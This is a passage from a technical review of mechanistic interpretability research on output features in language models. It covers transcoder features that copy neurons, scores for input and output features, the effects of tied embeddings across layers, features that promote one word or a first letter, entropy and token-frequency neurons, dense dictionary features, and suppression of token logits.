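A feature and a neuron with the same statistics have similar direct effects on the next token, but they need not be the same thing. Before normalisation, the logit weights of a sum of two vectors are the sum of their logit weights. Two neurons that each raise five tokens can therefore make up one feature that raises ten, and so can a neuron that raises twenty tokens and another that lowers ten of those twenty. A decoder direction in the residual stream may combine the outputs of many neurons and attention heads from all earlier layers, and its logit weights don't show how many contributed.

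The Arabic-script feature of Bricken and colleagues is a clear example of such a combination. Because their SAE was trained on MLP neurons, they could read off how much each neuron contributes to the feature's direction. Twenty-seven neurons had coefficients with a magnitude of at least 0.1, and the three largest in magnitude were all negative. The neuron whose activity best matched the feature responded to a mixture of languages other than English. The tokens with its highest logit weights included Russian and Korean ones, while the weights for Arabic tokens averaged only slightly above zero. Someone studying the model one neuron at a time would have missed the feature. However, Bricken and colleagues chose this feature because it was easy to analyse, and they noted that others might be aligned with single neurons.

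*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) compares many more features. It correlates the activations of a random subset of features, from an SAE on the middle-layer residual stream of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with those of every neuron in all earlier layers. For 82% of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. However, correlated activity shows whether two units respond to the same text, and is only weak evidence of whether they write the same vector. Most output features are also outside the middle of a model.

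In late layers, the answer is different for at least one kind of dictionary, the transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) noticed that many transcoder features have a neuron with similar top and bottom tokens, similar activating text and a similar place in the model's computation. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, they then compared the weights directly in 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron.

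These models have gated neurons, which can either add or subtract their output vector. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign. At high activations, the two units respond to nearly unrelated input directions (roughly the sum and the difference of w_in and w_gate). They write exactly opposite vectors, so their logit weights have equal kurtosis and opposite skewness, and a single neuron can supply both a prediction unit and a suppression unit. A transcoder needs two features to copy such a neuron, because its features can only add their vectors. In a transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, neurons with at least one matching feature had a median of two, usually one for each sign.

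Neuron features make up a small part of most dictionaries but are active much more often than other features. Shabalin and Piotrowski report these shares for Gemma 3 models at two-thirds of their depth, using a threshold of 0.6:

| Model | Share of the dictionary | Share of all feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
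| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

At the stricter threshold of 0.7, neuron features make up 14% to 59% of active features, averaged over the second half of each model. They make up more than half in seven of the 13 transcoders. In most transcoders, the share is lower in the first half of the model. Many output features may therefore be close copies of known prediction and suppression neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not sort the features by their effect on the vocabulary, so their results do not show how many.

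A feature whose weights match a neuron's can still differ from that neuron. If a decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.7 with a neuron's output vector, only about half of its squared length lies along that vector, and the rest can raise or lower other tokens. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, neuron features were also active only about a third as often as their neurons. Some features seem to improve on the neurons they draw on. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", the three most relevant neurons in layer 22 each respond to several unrelated things, but the transcoder has features that mix two to four neurons and respond specifically to "red".

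Features without a matching neuron are less certain to reflect something in the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two SAEs on the output of the same MLP, changing only the random starting weights. Of the neuron features in one SAE, 83% had a close counterpart in the other, compared with 1.2% of the remaining features. A feature that disappears after retraining is a poor candidate for a part of the model, even if its list of tokens is coherent. The result depends on the type of dictionary, though. A JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 features had about 67,000 that reappeared in a second training run, but only about 13,000 neuron features in total. Most of the stable features were therefore not copies of single neurons, and Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain what they are.

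Transcoders and MLP-output SAEs are also the dictionaries most likely to contain neurons, since they reproduce what the neurons of a single layer write. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not study SAEs on the residual stream, and nobody seems to have directly compared the decoder directions of such SAEs with the output weights of neurons. The features that Bloom and Lin sorted are so far known to resemble prediction, suppression and partition neurons only in function.

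## In which layers do output features appear?

Prediction neurons become common from about the midpoint of a model onwards, and output features are also concentrated in the later layers. The early layers are harder to judge. In Gemma 2, many early features have logit weights just like those of an output feature, but steering with most of them doesn't promote their top tokens.

### Input and output scores

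Arad and colleagues gave each feature two scores, both based on ℓ, the 20 tokens with the highest logit weights. For the input score, they took 20 to 100 sentences in which the feature was strongly active and noted the token in each sentence where it peaked. If T is the set of these tokens, the score is

S_in = |{t ∈ T : t ∈ ℓ}| / |T|

which is the share of the activating tokens that also appear in ℓ.

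The output score requires an intervention. They gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raised the feature's activation by ten times the largest activation of any feature. They then found which of the 20 tokens ranked highest in the model's new prediction. If that token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has |V| tokens, then

P = (1 − r / |V|) p

S_out = P(with steering) − P(without steering)

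In practice, the rank has little effect on the output score. A token with a probability of at least 0.01 cannot rank below 100th, and Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the factor in brackets is at least 0.9996. After a neutral prompt, the 20 tokens usually have low probabilities before steering. The output score is therefore close to the probability that the steered model gives to the most likely of them.

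The table shows the scores of five features in Gemma 2 models.

| Top tokens of the feature | Layer | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spellings of "primary" | 8 | 0.82 | 0.000005 |
| Forms of "exposure" | 16 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Forms of "contact" | 18 | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| Spellings of "profile" | 19 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| Forms of "hair" | 22 | 0 | 0.81 |

The "primary" feature is close to one extreme because it mainly detects its word, and the "hair" feature is close to the other because it promotes its word without activating on it.

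Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B (2,600 features) and 9B (4,200 features). In the first half of both models, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, input scores fell to nearly zero and output scores rose. In the layers between, both scores were low. Few features scored highly on both measures.

The output score counts only a feature's top 20 tokens under the logit lens, so it misses effects on other tokens. Strong steering with the "primary" feature makes the model repeat "school", which is a large effect, but the feature's score is almost zero because "school" is not in its top 20. The "contact" feature similarly makes the model write "lenses", but its score is far higher because "lenses" is in its top 20. A low score therefore means that a feature does not promote the expected tokens, though it may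 still promote others.

The score is also higher for features with narrow targets. If a feature promoted 500 tokens equally, none of them could have a probability above 0.002, so its output score could not exceed 0.002. Suppression features also score low, since they mainly affect the bottom of the list. This matters most at the very end of a model, where suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons.

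In the last layers, the score also depends on the logit weights more than it appears to. After the final layer, only the normalisation and the unembedding remain. If the steering vector is much larger than the rest of the residual stream, the normalised vector is close to N(d), and the model's logits are close to the feature's logit weights. The score then mainly measures how far the top weights stand out from the others. A feature could score highly even if it is normally too weak to affect the prediction.

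Using one steering factor for all layers could also distort the comparison. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tested features at a range of strengths in a model with 9 billion parameters. Even at the highest strength, 2.7% of the features at layer 20 and 46% at layer 36 did not respond. *Many Are My Names* (2026) left out layer 29 of 34 in Gemma 3 4B because steering there had little effect on the text. Arad and colleagues scale their intervention to the model's own activations, which may offset some of this difficulty. If late features are harder to steer with, this would lower their output scores, so it cannot explain why the scores rise.

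### Measuring the coherence of the top tokens

Liu and Deng used only the weights, which allowed them to classify every feature in a dictionary. They call a feature "semantic" if its logit weights pick out a coherent group of tokens, and they test this with three measures:

- Levenshtein similarity compares the spelling of the top ten tokens. For each pair, it is 1 minus the number of single-character edits that turn one token into the other, divided by the length of the longer token. The similarity of "hair" and "hairs" is 0.8, and that of "drinks" and "coffee" is 0.
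- Cosine similarity compares the embeddings of the same ten tokens, again pair by pair.
- Top-100 entropy measures how evenly the feature's effect is spread. Liu and Deng apply a softmax to the 100 highest logit weights and compute the entropy of the result. It is 0 if one token has all the probability and about 4.6 if all 100 have equal shares.

None of these measures has a natural cutoff, so they set each cutoff at the median for a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model (layer 16 in Gemma 2 2B, 27 in Gemma 2 9B and 20 in Llama 3.1 8B). They chose this depth after inspecting features by hand and judging that those there were well formed but not yet too specialised. A feature in any layer counts as semantic if it passes all three cutoffs.

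In both Gemma models, the share of semantic features is high in the first layers, falls towards the middle and rises near the end. It averages 24% in the 2B model and 26% in the 9B model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share starts near zero and climbs to over 50% at the last layer, meaning that more than half of that layer's features beat the median feature of layer 20 on all three measures.

Liu and Deng also tried stricter and looser cutoffs. The table gives the average share of semantic features across all layers for each cutoff. A higher percentile is a stricter cutoff.

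| Percentile used as the cutoff | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | 50.4% | 50.5% | 33.4% |
| 50th | 24.0% | 25.6% | 20.8% |
| 75th | 9.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% |

The share depends heavily on the cutoff, so "a quarter of Gemma's features are semantic" would mean little by itself. The shape of the curve is much more stable. Across this range, each curve had a rank correlation of at least 0.95 with the original.

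The heights of the curves are not comparable between models either, because a Llama feature can pass the entropy cutoff with a much less concentrated token list. The cutoff is 0.61 for Gemma 2 2B, the entropy of an even split between about 1.8 tokens, and 2.91 for Llama, which corresponds to about 18 tokens.

To check their labels, Liu and Deng showed another language model, Llama 3 70B, the top five tokens of thousands of features and asked whether each set had one coherent meaning. Its answers matched their labels about 91% of the time. However, they only used features that had passed all three tests or failed all three, which left out borderline cases. The spelling test is also a questionable requirement for coherence. A feature that promotes "coffee", "tea" and "soda" has an obvious theme but could fail because the words are spelled so differently.

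### Why tied embeddings produce a U-shape

The high share of semantic features in Gemma's first layers seems to contradict the low output scores that Arad and colleagues found there. Both studies used residual-stream dictionaries from the *Gemma Scope* collection, so the features themselves are unlikely to explain the difference.

In the first layers, the residual stream still consists largely of the current token's embedding. A feature that detects the token t has to help rebuild this vector, so its decoder direction points roughly along the embedding e(t). If u(v) is the unembedding row of a token v, and one leaves normalisation aside, the feature's logit weight on v is roughly proportional to

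u(v) · e(t)

With tied embeddings, u(v) and e(v) are the same vector, so the weight is usually highest for t itself, followed by tokens with similar embeddings, such as other spellings of the same word. The resulting list is coherent and sharply peaked.

Without tying, u(t) and e(t) can point in unrelated directions. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compares the two matrices in an untied version of OLMo-1B. The average cosine similarity between a token's input and output vectors was 0.01 before fitting a linear map from one matrix to the other, and 0.57 after. The two matrices therefore arrange tokens in partly similar ways but use different coordinates, and the logit lens does not convert between them. A token detector in the first layers of such a model will usually have logit weights that look like noise.

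The logit weights of early features can be misleading, as they are in GPT-2 Small, which has tied embeddings. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found 364 features in this model that activate mainly on one word and its variants, 331 of them in the first layer. For 89% of such features, the token with the highest logit weight was also the one that activated the feature most strongly, compared with 12% of other features. Most of these word detectors would look like output features if judged by their logit weights alone.

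Liu and Deng tested this explanation by also multiplying each feature's encoder direction, which determines what the feature reads, by the token embeddings. They repeated their analysis on the resulting lists, with new cutoffs from an early layer. In Gemma 2, the curve was again U-shaped. This is expected because the embeddings are tied and each feature's encoder and decoder directions are similar (the average cosine similarity in the 9B model is about 0.8). In Llama, the new curve was almost the reverse of the old one, very high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the model. Llama thus has many early features for particular tokens, but they appear only in the encoder lists.

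The two studies suggest that the left side of Gemma's U consists mostly of input features and the right side mostly of output features. Ablation supports this interpretation. When Cho and colleagues removed features aligned with a single token from Gemma 2 2B, that token's logit fell by an average of 0.02 for features in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 for features in the last quarter. Removing the early features disturbed the logit-lens readings of later layers about seven times as much as removing the late ones.

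Tied embeddings also affect the input score, which is high only if the tokens that activate a feature also top its logit weights. Tying produces this overlap for token detectors. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has untied embeddings, a perfect detector for "primary" could have an input score of zero. Repeating the work of Arad and colleagues on an untied model would require comparing the activating tokens with the encoder list instead.

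### The gap in the middle

Both methods find few features with clear token lists in the middle layers. In Llama, the encoder and decoder curves cross at layer 11 of 32, where each method labels less than 1% of the features as semantic. *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports a similar gap for transcoders. It uses the features' weights to describe them in terms of particular tokens, then measures the share of descriptions that hold up. In Gemma 2 2B, this share was lowest at layer 12 and only partly recovered in later layers. The share also dipped in a Llama model, but not in GPT-2.

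Some late features in Gemma 2 2B linked a token to a likely next word, such as "apologize" to "for". The "apologize" feature responds to a specific token and has a clear effect on the output, but it would have a low input score unless "apologize" were also among its top logit weights.

Middle-layer features without a clear token list may have other functions, such as directing attention. Liu and Deng multiplied each decoder direction by the query and key matrices of the next layer's attention heads, which determine which earlier positions each head reads from. In Gemma 2, the resulting scores were low in the early and late layers and high in the middle, the opposite of the U-shape. Features without coherent token lists also tended to score higher than features with them. In Llama, most scores were negative, but their magnitude also peaked in the middle.

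Middle-layer features can still change the output through later layers. *From Input to Output* (2026) found that neither the text that activates such a feature nor its logit weights reliably describe this effect. It therefore scores each feature by how the model's predictions change when researchers intervene on it. This method doesn't require the logit lens to identify the right tokens in advance, but the comparison by layer covers only 100 features, 20 from each of five layers.

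### Other models and dictionaries

Results from Gemma 3 are broadly consistent with those from Gemma 2. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) counted features in Gemma 3 4B that were linked to particular nouns the model was about to predict. The number rose quickly from about 1,500 at layer 17, halfway through the model, to 3,500 at layer 24, and then stayed level. The count is based on when features are active, so it does not show that they raise the probability of those nouns.

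Most of these studies use dictionaries trained on the residual stream, so they can count the same effect on a token's probability in several successive layers. The counts are therefore a good guide to where output features appear, but a poorer guide to where the model first computes their effects. The late recovery in *Circuit Insights* helps locate that computation because a transcoder represents only what one MLP adds.

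It is also unclear how much of the difference between Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 comes from tied embeddings. The geometry gives a good reason to expect tied embeddings to matter, but the models differ in other ways, and so do their dictionaries. The Gemma dictionaries have 16,384 features per layer and use JumpReLU, while the Llama dictionaries have 32,768 and were trained with TopK. The choice of dictionary can change the results even within one model. In Gemma 3 1B, Cho and colleagues compared how much the token's logit fell when they removed single-token features and when they removed comparable features. Removing single-token features lowered it significantly more in 9 of 26 layers with one set of dictionaries, and in 18 of 25 with another.

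A Llama model with tied embeddings would make a better comparison. Llama 3.2 ties its embeddings, according to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026). *ScopeSAE* (2026) trains a dictionary across only layers 3 to 11 of the 16 layers in the 1B version, so it omits the late layers, where output features should be most common.

Researchers could also test Liu and Deng's explanation on the Qwen3 family. Lopardo and colleagues note that Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters tie their embeddings, while those with 8 billion or more use separate matrices. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides layer-by-layer dictionaries for several Qwen3 models, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds dictionaries for instruction-tuned versions, including some for MLP outputs. If the explanation is right, the small models should have a U-shaped curve and the large ones a curve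 that rises from near zero. Nobody seems to have published this comparison.

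## What do output features in the last layers control?

Output features near the end of a model differ in how much of the vocabulary they affect. Some promote a single word, while others act on a large set of tokens that begin with the same letter. A few change the model's confidence without favouring any recognisable set of tokens.

### Features that promote one word

Ameisen and colleagues label an output feature "say X" if it promotes the token X. Their made-up acronym shows how a model activates such a feature. To trace how the 18-layer model gets from "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" to "DAG", they drew an attribution graph, a diagram that links the tokens of the prompt, the active features and the output. An edge from feature s to feature t has the size

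A = a(s) × w(s, t)

Here a(s) is the activation of s. The weight w(s, t) measures how strongly the vectors that s writes point along the encoder direction of t, including vectors that attention heads carry from one token position to another. If a feature for "Digital" has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a later feature, the edge between them is 1.5. The edges into a feature add up to the input of its activation function, so the feature becomes active only if their sum passes its threshold. This addition works because the researchers hold the attention patterns and normalisation scale at their values on the original prompt.

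The main edges in the acronym graph are as follows. An underscore stands for any letter.

| From | To | How the effect travels |
|---|---|---|
| Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" | First-letter features, such as "say _A" | Attention heads carry information about each word to the last position, where MLPs amplify it |
| First-letter features | "say DA_" and "say DAG" | Each letter adds to the input of features for longer pieces of the acronym |
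| "say DAG" | Logit of "DAG" | The unembedding turns the feature's vectors into a higher score |
| Features for the three words | Logit of "DAG" | Attention heads carry the vectors to the last position, and no later MLP changes them |
| "in an acronym" | Logit of "DAG" | The feature raises the score of an acronym as the continuation |

Most boxes in the graph stand for several features. For example, three features respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts, but all three lead to the same later features because the word begins with D. The word "National" has little influence on the result. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects which tokens the attention heads attend to, which the graph can't show because the attention patterns are fixed.

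An attribution graph describes the dictionary's approximation of the model, so the researchers also tested the graph's edges in the model itself. They reversed the sign of each group's activations, which is a stronger change than setting them to zero. Reversing the features for a word weakened the features for its initial, and reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_".

Another test measured how much of the effect passes through the late features. The researchers reversed an "Analytics" feature over a range of layers and prevented the other features in that range from reacting. The effect on "DAG" levelled off before layer 13, then shrank as the range extended into the layers that contain "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG". The word "Analytics" therefore affects the output mostly through these features.

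*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes a "say Austin" feature group in Claude 3.5 Haiku, found when the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the paper's attribution graph, "Dallas" activates features for Texas, and "capital" activates a feature group labelled "say a capital". Both then help activate "say Austin".

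Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened Texas and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model output other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model output answers that were not capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model output "Sacramento". These results are good evidence that "say Austin" combines two separate pieces of information. However, the method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

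In the same model, a feature can promote all the numbers that share some property. Ameisen and colleagues traced how the model completes "36+59=". Some features promote numbers that end in 5, and others promote numbers in the right range, around 92. Neither group alone is enough to pick out the answer, but their contributions to the logits add up, and 95 is promoted by both. Almost no features represent the complete answer until the very last layers.

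### Features for a first letter

Gemma 2 2B has features that act on a much larger set, the tokens that begin with a particular letter. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, call these alphabet latents. They found them with a simple test on each feature's logit weights:

1. Take the 100 tokens with the highest weights and the 100 with the lowest.
2. Ignore any space at the start of a token.
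3. Select the feature if at least 90 tokens in either group of 100 begin with the same character.

At layer 25, the model's last, 114 of the 16,384 features passed. Chance can't explain this, because even if a fifth of the vocabulary began with the same letter, a random group of 100 tokens would contain only about 20 such tokens.

Sun and colleagues call a feature dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. Of the 114 alphabet features, 21 are dense, making up 20% of the dense features in that layer. The table shows examples, with the share of the 100 tokens that begin with the feature's first letter.

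| Letters | Density | Share of the 100 tokens | Some of the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 16% | 98% | " RI", " rb", "getR" |
| T | 16% | 99% | " TT", "TC", " tc" |
| C | 14% | 93% | " CC", "getC", " c" |
| B, usually followed by R | 0.6% | 91% | " Br", "BR", "bra" |
| S, usually followed by L | 0.6% | 95% | " SL", "sl", " Slide" |
| C, usually followed by U | 0.6% | 91% | " Cur", "CUR", " Kur" |

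Several features often affect tokens that begin with the same letter. The broad ones mostly affect short tokens that share only their first letter. The narrow ones are active far less often and affect longer tokens that share two or more letters. Sun and colleagues attribute this to feature splitting, in which a dictionary represents one broad pattern with several more specific features. They suggest the split may depend on how common each letter combination is.

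Some exceptions in the lists suggest that these features may track something slightly different from the first character of a token. "getR" and "getC" begin with a G, but they are names from computer code in which the part after "get" starts with R or C. " Kur" begins with the wrong letter for its feature but sounds like "Cur". These few exceptions are not enough to establish what the features track.

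The densities also show that these features can't be firm predictions. The R feature has a density of 16%, but far fewer English words begin with R, so it must often be active before words that begin with other letters. It might slightly raise the odds of R-words wherever one is plausible, or it might lower them. Features of both kinds can pass the test, and the published examples aren't labeled as promoting or suppressing.

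Earlier research found features for the first letter of the current token. Gemma 2's tied embeddings make it easy to mistake such a feature for one that affects the next token. This is less of a concern at layer 25, because no later layer can change what the feature writes. But Sun and colleagues did not ablate or steer these features, so the size of their effect is unknown.

### Features that change the model's confidence

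Other dense features at layer 25 have top tokens that make no sense as a group. Many of these tokens are "under-trained", meaning they are in the vocabulary but hardly ever appeared in the training text. Because of the unembedding, the usual method of interpreting an output feature by its top tokens fails for these features.

A singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix splits the residual stream into perpendicular directions and gives each one a singular value, which measures how much a vector of length 1 along that direction changes the logits overall. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, calculated these values for GPT-2 Small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. The values drop sharply at around the 755th direction and are close to zero after that, so the last dozen or so directions form a near-nullspace, a part of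 the residual stream that has almost no direct effect on the logits.

A vector in the near-nullspace can still change the prediction, because the final normalisation divides the whole residual stream vector by its scale. Let n be the part of the vector in the near-nullspace, r the rest, and m the number of dimensions. In models such as Gemma, which do not subtract the mean, the logits are approximately

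z ≈ √m · W_U r / √(‖r‖² + ‖n‖²)

with the learned weights of the normalisation included in W_U. The near-nullspace part has dropped out of the numerator but is still in the denominator. A larger n therefore shrinks all the logits by the same factor.

Suppose that n starts at zero and the model then writes a vector there that is 1.73 times as long as r. The denominator doubles, so every logit halves. For the four-token vocabulary used earlier, the result is:

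| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2 | 0.53 | 1 | 0.39 |
| dog | 1 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| the | 1 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| ) | 0 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.14 |

The ranking of the tokens stays the same, but their probabilities move closer together. The entropy rises from 1.16 to 1.33, where 1.39 would mean all four tokens were equally likely. This has the same effect as raising the "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more varied.

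To find features that use this mechanism, Sun and colleagues measured how much of each encoder direction lies in the ten directions with the lowest singular values. At layer 25, only 0.4% of the features had more than 20% of their length in those ten directions. Three quarters of these nullspace features were dense, and those dense ones made up 40% of the dense features in the layer.

The researchers then ablated the strongest nullspace features by removing each feature's decoder direction from the residual stream. Some of these ablations changed the entropy of the model's predictions much more than ablating random features did. Feature 14325 had by far the largest effect. Removing it lowered the entropy, so the model became more confident.

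They repeated the ablation while holding the normalisation scale at its original value. The change in entropy became much smaller, which suggests that the feature affects entropy mostly through the scale rather than by acting directly on the logits. The activations of feature 14325 and its opposite, feature 13748, also closely tracked the model's entropy on ordinary text.

Other nullspace features had almost no effect on entropy, so being in the near-nullspace is not enough to show that a feature regulates confidence. Sun and colleagues speculate that some of these features may be involved in attention sinks, a pattern in which attention heads attend to the first token when no other token is more useful.

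Logit weights and attribution graphs both treat the normalization scale as fixed, so neither can show how a nullspace feature flattens the logits. Fixing the scale can also cause errors for other parts of a model. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) estimated the direct effects of GPT-2 Small's attention heads on the logit of the correct token with the scale fixed, and compared these estimates with the actual effects. The estimates were off by an average of 49% of the actual effects.

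### Entropy neurons

The nullspace features resemble the entropy neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2. These neurons have unusually large output weights but almost no direct effect on particular logits. The large weights are puzzling because training usually includes weight decay, which shrinks weights that do nothing useful.

Stolfo and colleagues explained the puzzle by showing that six entropy neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small write almost entirely into the near-nullspace. They replaced each neuron's activation with its average over 25,600 tokens and measured the change in the model's loss, first letting the normalisation's scale vary and then holding it fixed. For random neurons, the change was about the same either way. For entropy neurons, holding the scale fixed made the change much smaller, in some cases reducing it to a small fraction. The researchers found similar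 neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

Baroni and colleagues tested the explanation by removing the mechanism. They replaced the varying scale in every normalisation step of GPT-2 Medium with a fixed number, fine-tuning the model as they went. Ablating any of the top three entropy neurons made the original model's predictions worse but had no effect on the altered model. Fine-tuning alone weakened the neurons but did not disable them. The altered model was also overconfident, with its average entropy down from 2.86 to 2.53, though Baroni and colleagues think the loss of the entropy neurons is only part of the reason.

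A model can benefit from lowering its own confidence because confident mistakes incur a high loss in training. One text that Stolfo and colleagues examined contains the misspelling "Mesotheraphy". After "Mes", GPT-2 Small confidently but wrongly predicts "otherapy". Entropy neuron 2378 is active at this point and reduces the loss from the mistake, but it slightly increases the loss when the model's confident prediction is right.

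The same neuron also becomes more active when a text repeats itself. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model sequences of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy. During the copy, the model could predict each token with great confidence. Preventing the neuron's activation from rising above its earlier average cut the entropy of these predictions by up to 70%. Attention heads that detect repetition seem to activate the neuron, since disabling three of them brought its activation close to its normal level. *Context Copying Modulation*, a 2025 paper, considers a possible consequence of this link, that entropy neurons help regulate how much a model copies from its context.

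Entropy neurons probably don't explain why chat models differ in confidence from their base models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that the two versions share most of their entropy neurons, with very similar weights. But this comparison covers only the weights, and the same neurons could be active at different times in the two models.

### Token frequency neurons

A model can also become less confident by falling back on how common each token is. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that do this by changing the logits directly. Such a neuron adds an amount proportional to the logarithm of each token's frequency f in the training text, so the new probabilities are

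p_new(t) ∝ p(t) · f(t)^c

where c depends on the neuron's activation and output weights. If "the" is 100 times as common as "cat", a c of 0.1 multiplies the odds of "the" against "cat" by about 1.6. A negative c favours the rarer token. Like a partition feature, such a neuron affects the whole vocabulary, but the change varies gradually with frequency.

To identify these neurons in Pythia 410M, the researchers ablated each neuron in the last layer, then restored only the part of the logits that follows token frequency. For some neurons, this removed much of the ablation's effect on the loss, which shows that they affect the loss largely through that part of the logits. The researchers also found such neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B.

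When one of these neurons, number 417, becomes more active, the model's predictions move closer to the overall token frequencies, even though the neuron's output weights suppress common tokens and promote rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model on average predicts common tokens more often than their frequency justifies, so suppressing them brings the predictions closer to the true frequencies.

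In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) give a more general account that includes these neurons. They found that a single direction in the residual stream approximately encodes the training text's token frequencies in every Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia model they examined. Multiplying this direction by the unembedding and applying a softmax gives roughly these frequencies. The final vector's position along this direction, which they call λ, measures how much the model relies on token frequency. The frequencies have full weight at λ = 1 and none at λ = 0.

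In Llama models, λ is high at the start of a Wikipedia passage and falls as the model reads more of it. It stays high if researchers shuffle the tokens, so the fall depends on useful context and not just on length. On this account, a token frequency neuron is one of many components that can write along the direction. An attention head or a dictionary feature could also do so.

The two studies differ on what happens when a component pushes against this direction. In Llama 3.2 3B, Liu and colleagues found that lowering λ moved predictions away from the token frequencies, while neuron 417 in Pythia 410M moves predictions closer to them. Both results could be right, because a model that already gives too much weight to common tokens would come closer to the true frequencies by giving those tokens less weight. The effect of such a neuron would then depend on the model and the context as well as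 on the neuron's own weights.

Sun and colleagues did not look for dictionary features that act on token frequency. Comparing each feature's decoder direction with the direction Liu and colleagues describe could identify candidates.

### Are dense features a product of training the dictionary?

In Gemma 2 2B, the share of dense features hardly changes between layers 5 and 23, then rises in the last two layers. Dense features in the last few layers also span a different part of the residual stream from those in earlier layers. Many early dense features track a token's position in its sentence or paragraph, and some in the middle layers seem to track the current topic. Alphabet and nullspace features become more common near the final layer. This fits their function, since spelling and confidence matter for almost every prediction.

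Dictionary training is meant to produce features that are rarely active, so dense features have long looked like a failure of the method, and some researchers have added penalties to remove them. If dense features represent something real in the model, these penalties could hide signals that the model uses on a large share of tokens.

Sun and colleagues tested this by training new SAEs on layer 25. They trained one after removing the part of the residual stream spanned by the dense features of an existing SAE, and it had far fewer dense features. When they instead removed the part spanned by an equal number of features that were not dense, the new SAE still learned many dense ones. The results were similar with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 features. Longer training didn't reduce the number of dense features.

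This is strong evidence that dense features come from something in the model's activations, but weaker evidence that each feature is a meaningful unit. Two features that are active on most of the same tokens can be replaced by two mixtures of them that reconstruct the activations equally well, so SAE training does little to favor the meaningful pair.

Counting dense features also overstates the number of separate signals, because many come in pairs whose encoder and decoder directions are almost exactly opposite, such as features 14325 and 13748. Most features active on more than 30% of tokens belong to such a pair. An SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that can move in either direction along a line, just as a transcoder needs two to copy a gated neuron.

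Across all layers, Sun and colleagues could explain less than half of the dense features. At layer 25, up to 60% are either alphabet or nullspace features, but some of the nullspace features have no known function. They suspect that some dense features are noisy mixtures of several sparse ones, but they cannot reliably tell these from features that represent a single dense signal. Their classification comes mainly from one model, with one dictionary per layer.

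## Why would a model need features that make tokens less likely?

In principle, a model could predict text without ever lowering a logit. The softmax ignores a constant c added to every logit, because exp(c) multiplies both its numerator and its denominator. Any change that lowers some logits is therefore equivalent to one that lowers none. In the four-token vocabulary used earlier, lowering every token except "dog" by 2 gives the same probabilities as raising "dog" by 2:

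| Token | Original logit | After +2 on "dog" | After −2 on the other three | Probability in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.24 |
| dog | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.64 |
| the | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.09 |
| ) | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.03 |

"Suppression" is still a useful term when a feature changes the logits of a small, related set of tokens and leaves most others unchanged. Suppose a feature lowers the logits of 100 year tokens by 2 in GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257. Describing it as raising the other 50,157 by 2 would be equally correct but much less natural. Researchers often build the more natural description into their measurements by subtracting the average logit from every logit. On that scale, the feature lowers each year token's logit by 1.996 and raises every other token's by 0.004.

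Making a small set of tokens less likely is useful when the model has evidence against those tokens but none about what to predict instead. For example, if a feature lowers only the logits of year tokens, the odds between any two other tokens stay the same, and their probabilities all grow by the same factor.

A model also needs these features because layers can only add to the residual stream, so no layer can delete what an earlier one wrote. If earlier layers have made a year token too likely, a later layer has to add a vector that points the other way.

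### Suppression and uncertain predictions

Gurnee and colleagues observed that suppression neurons are active far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress than when it doesn't. For example, a neuron that makes years less likely is often active just before a token such as "1970".

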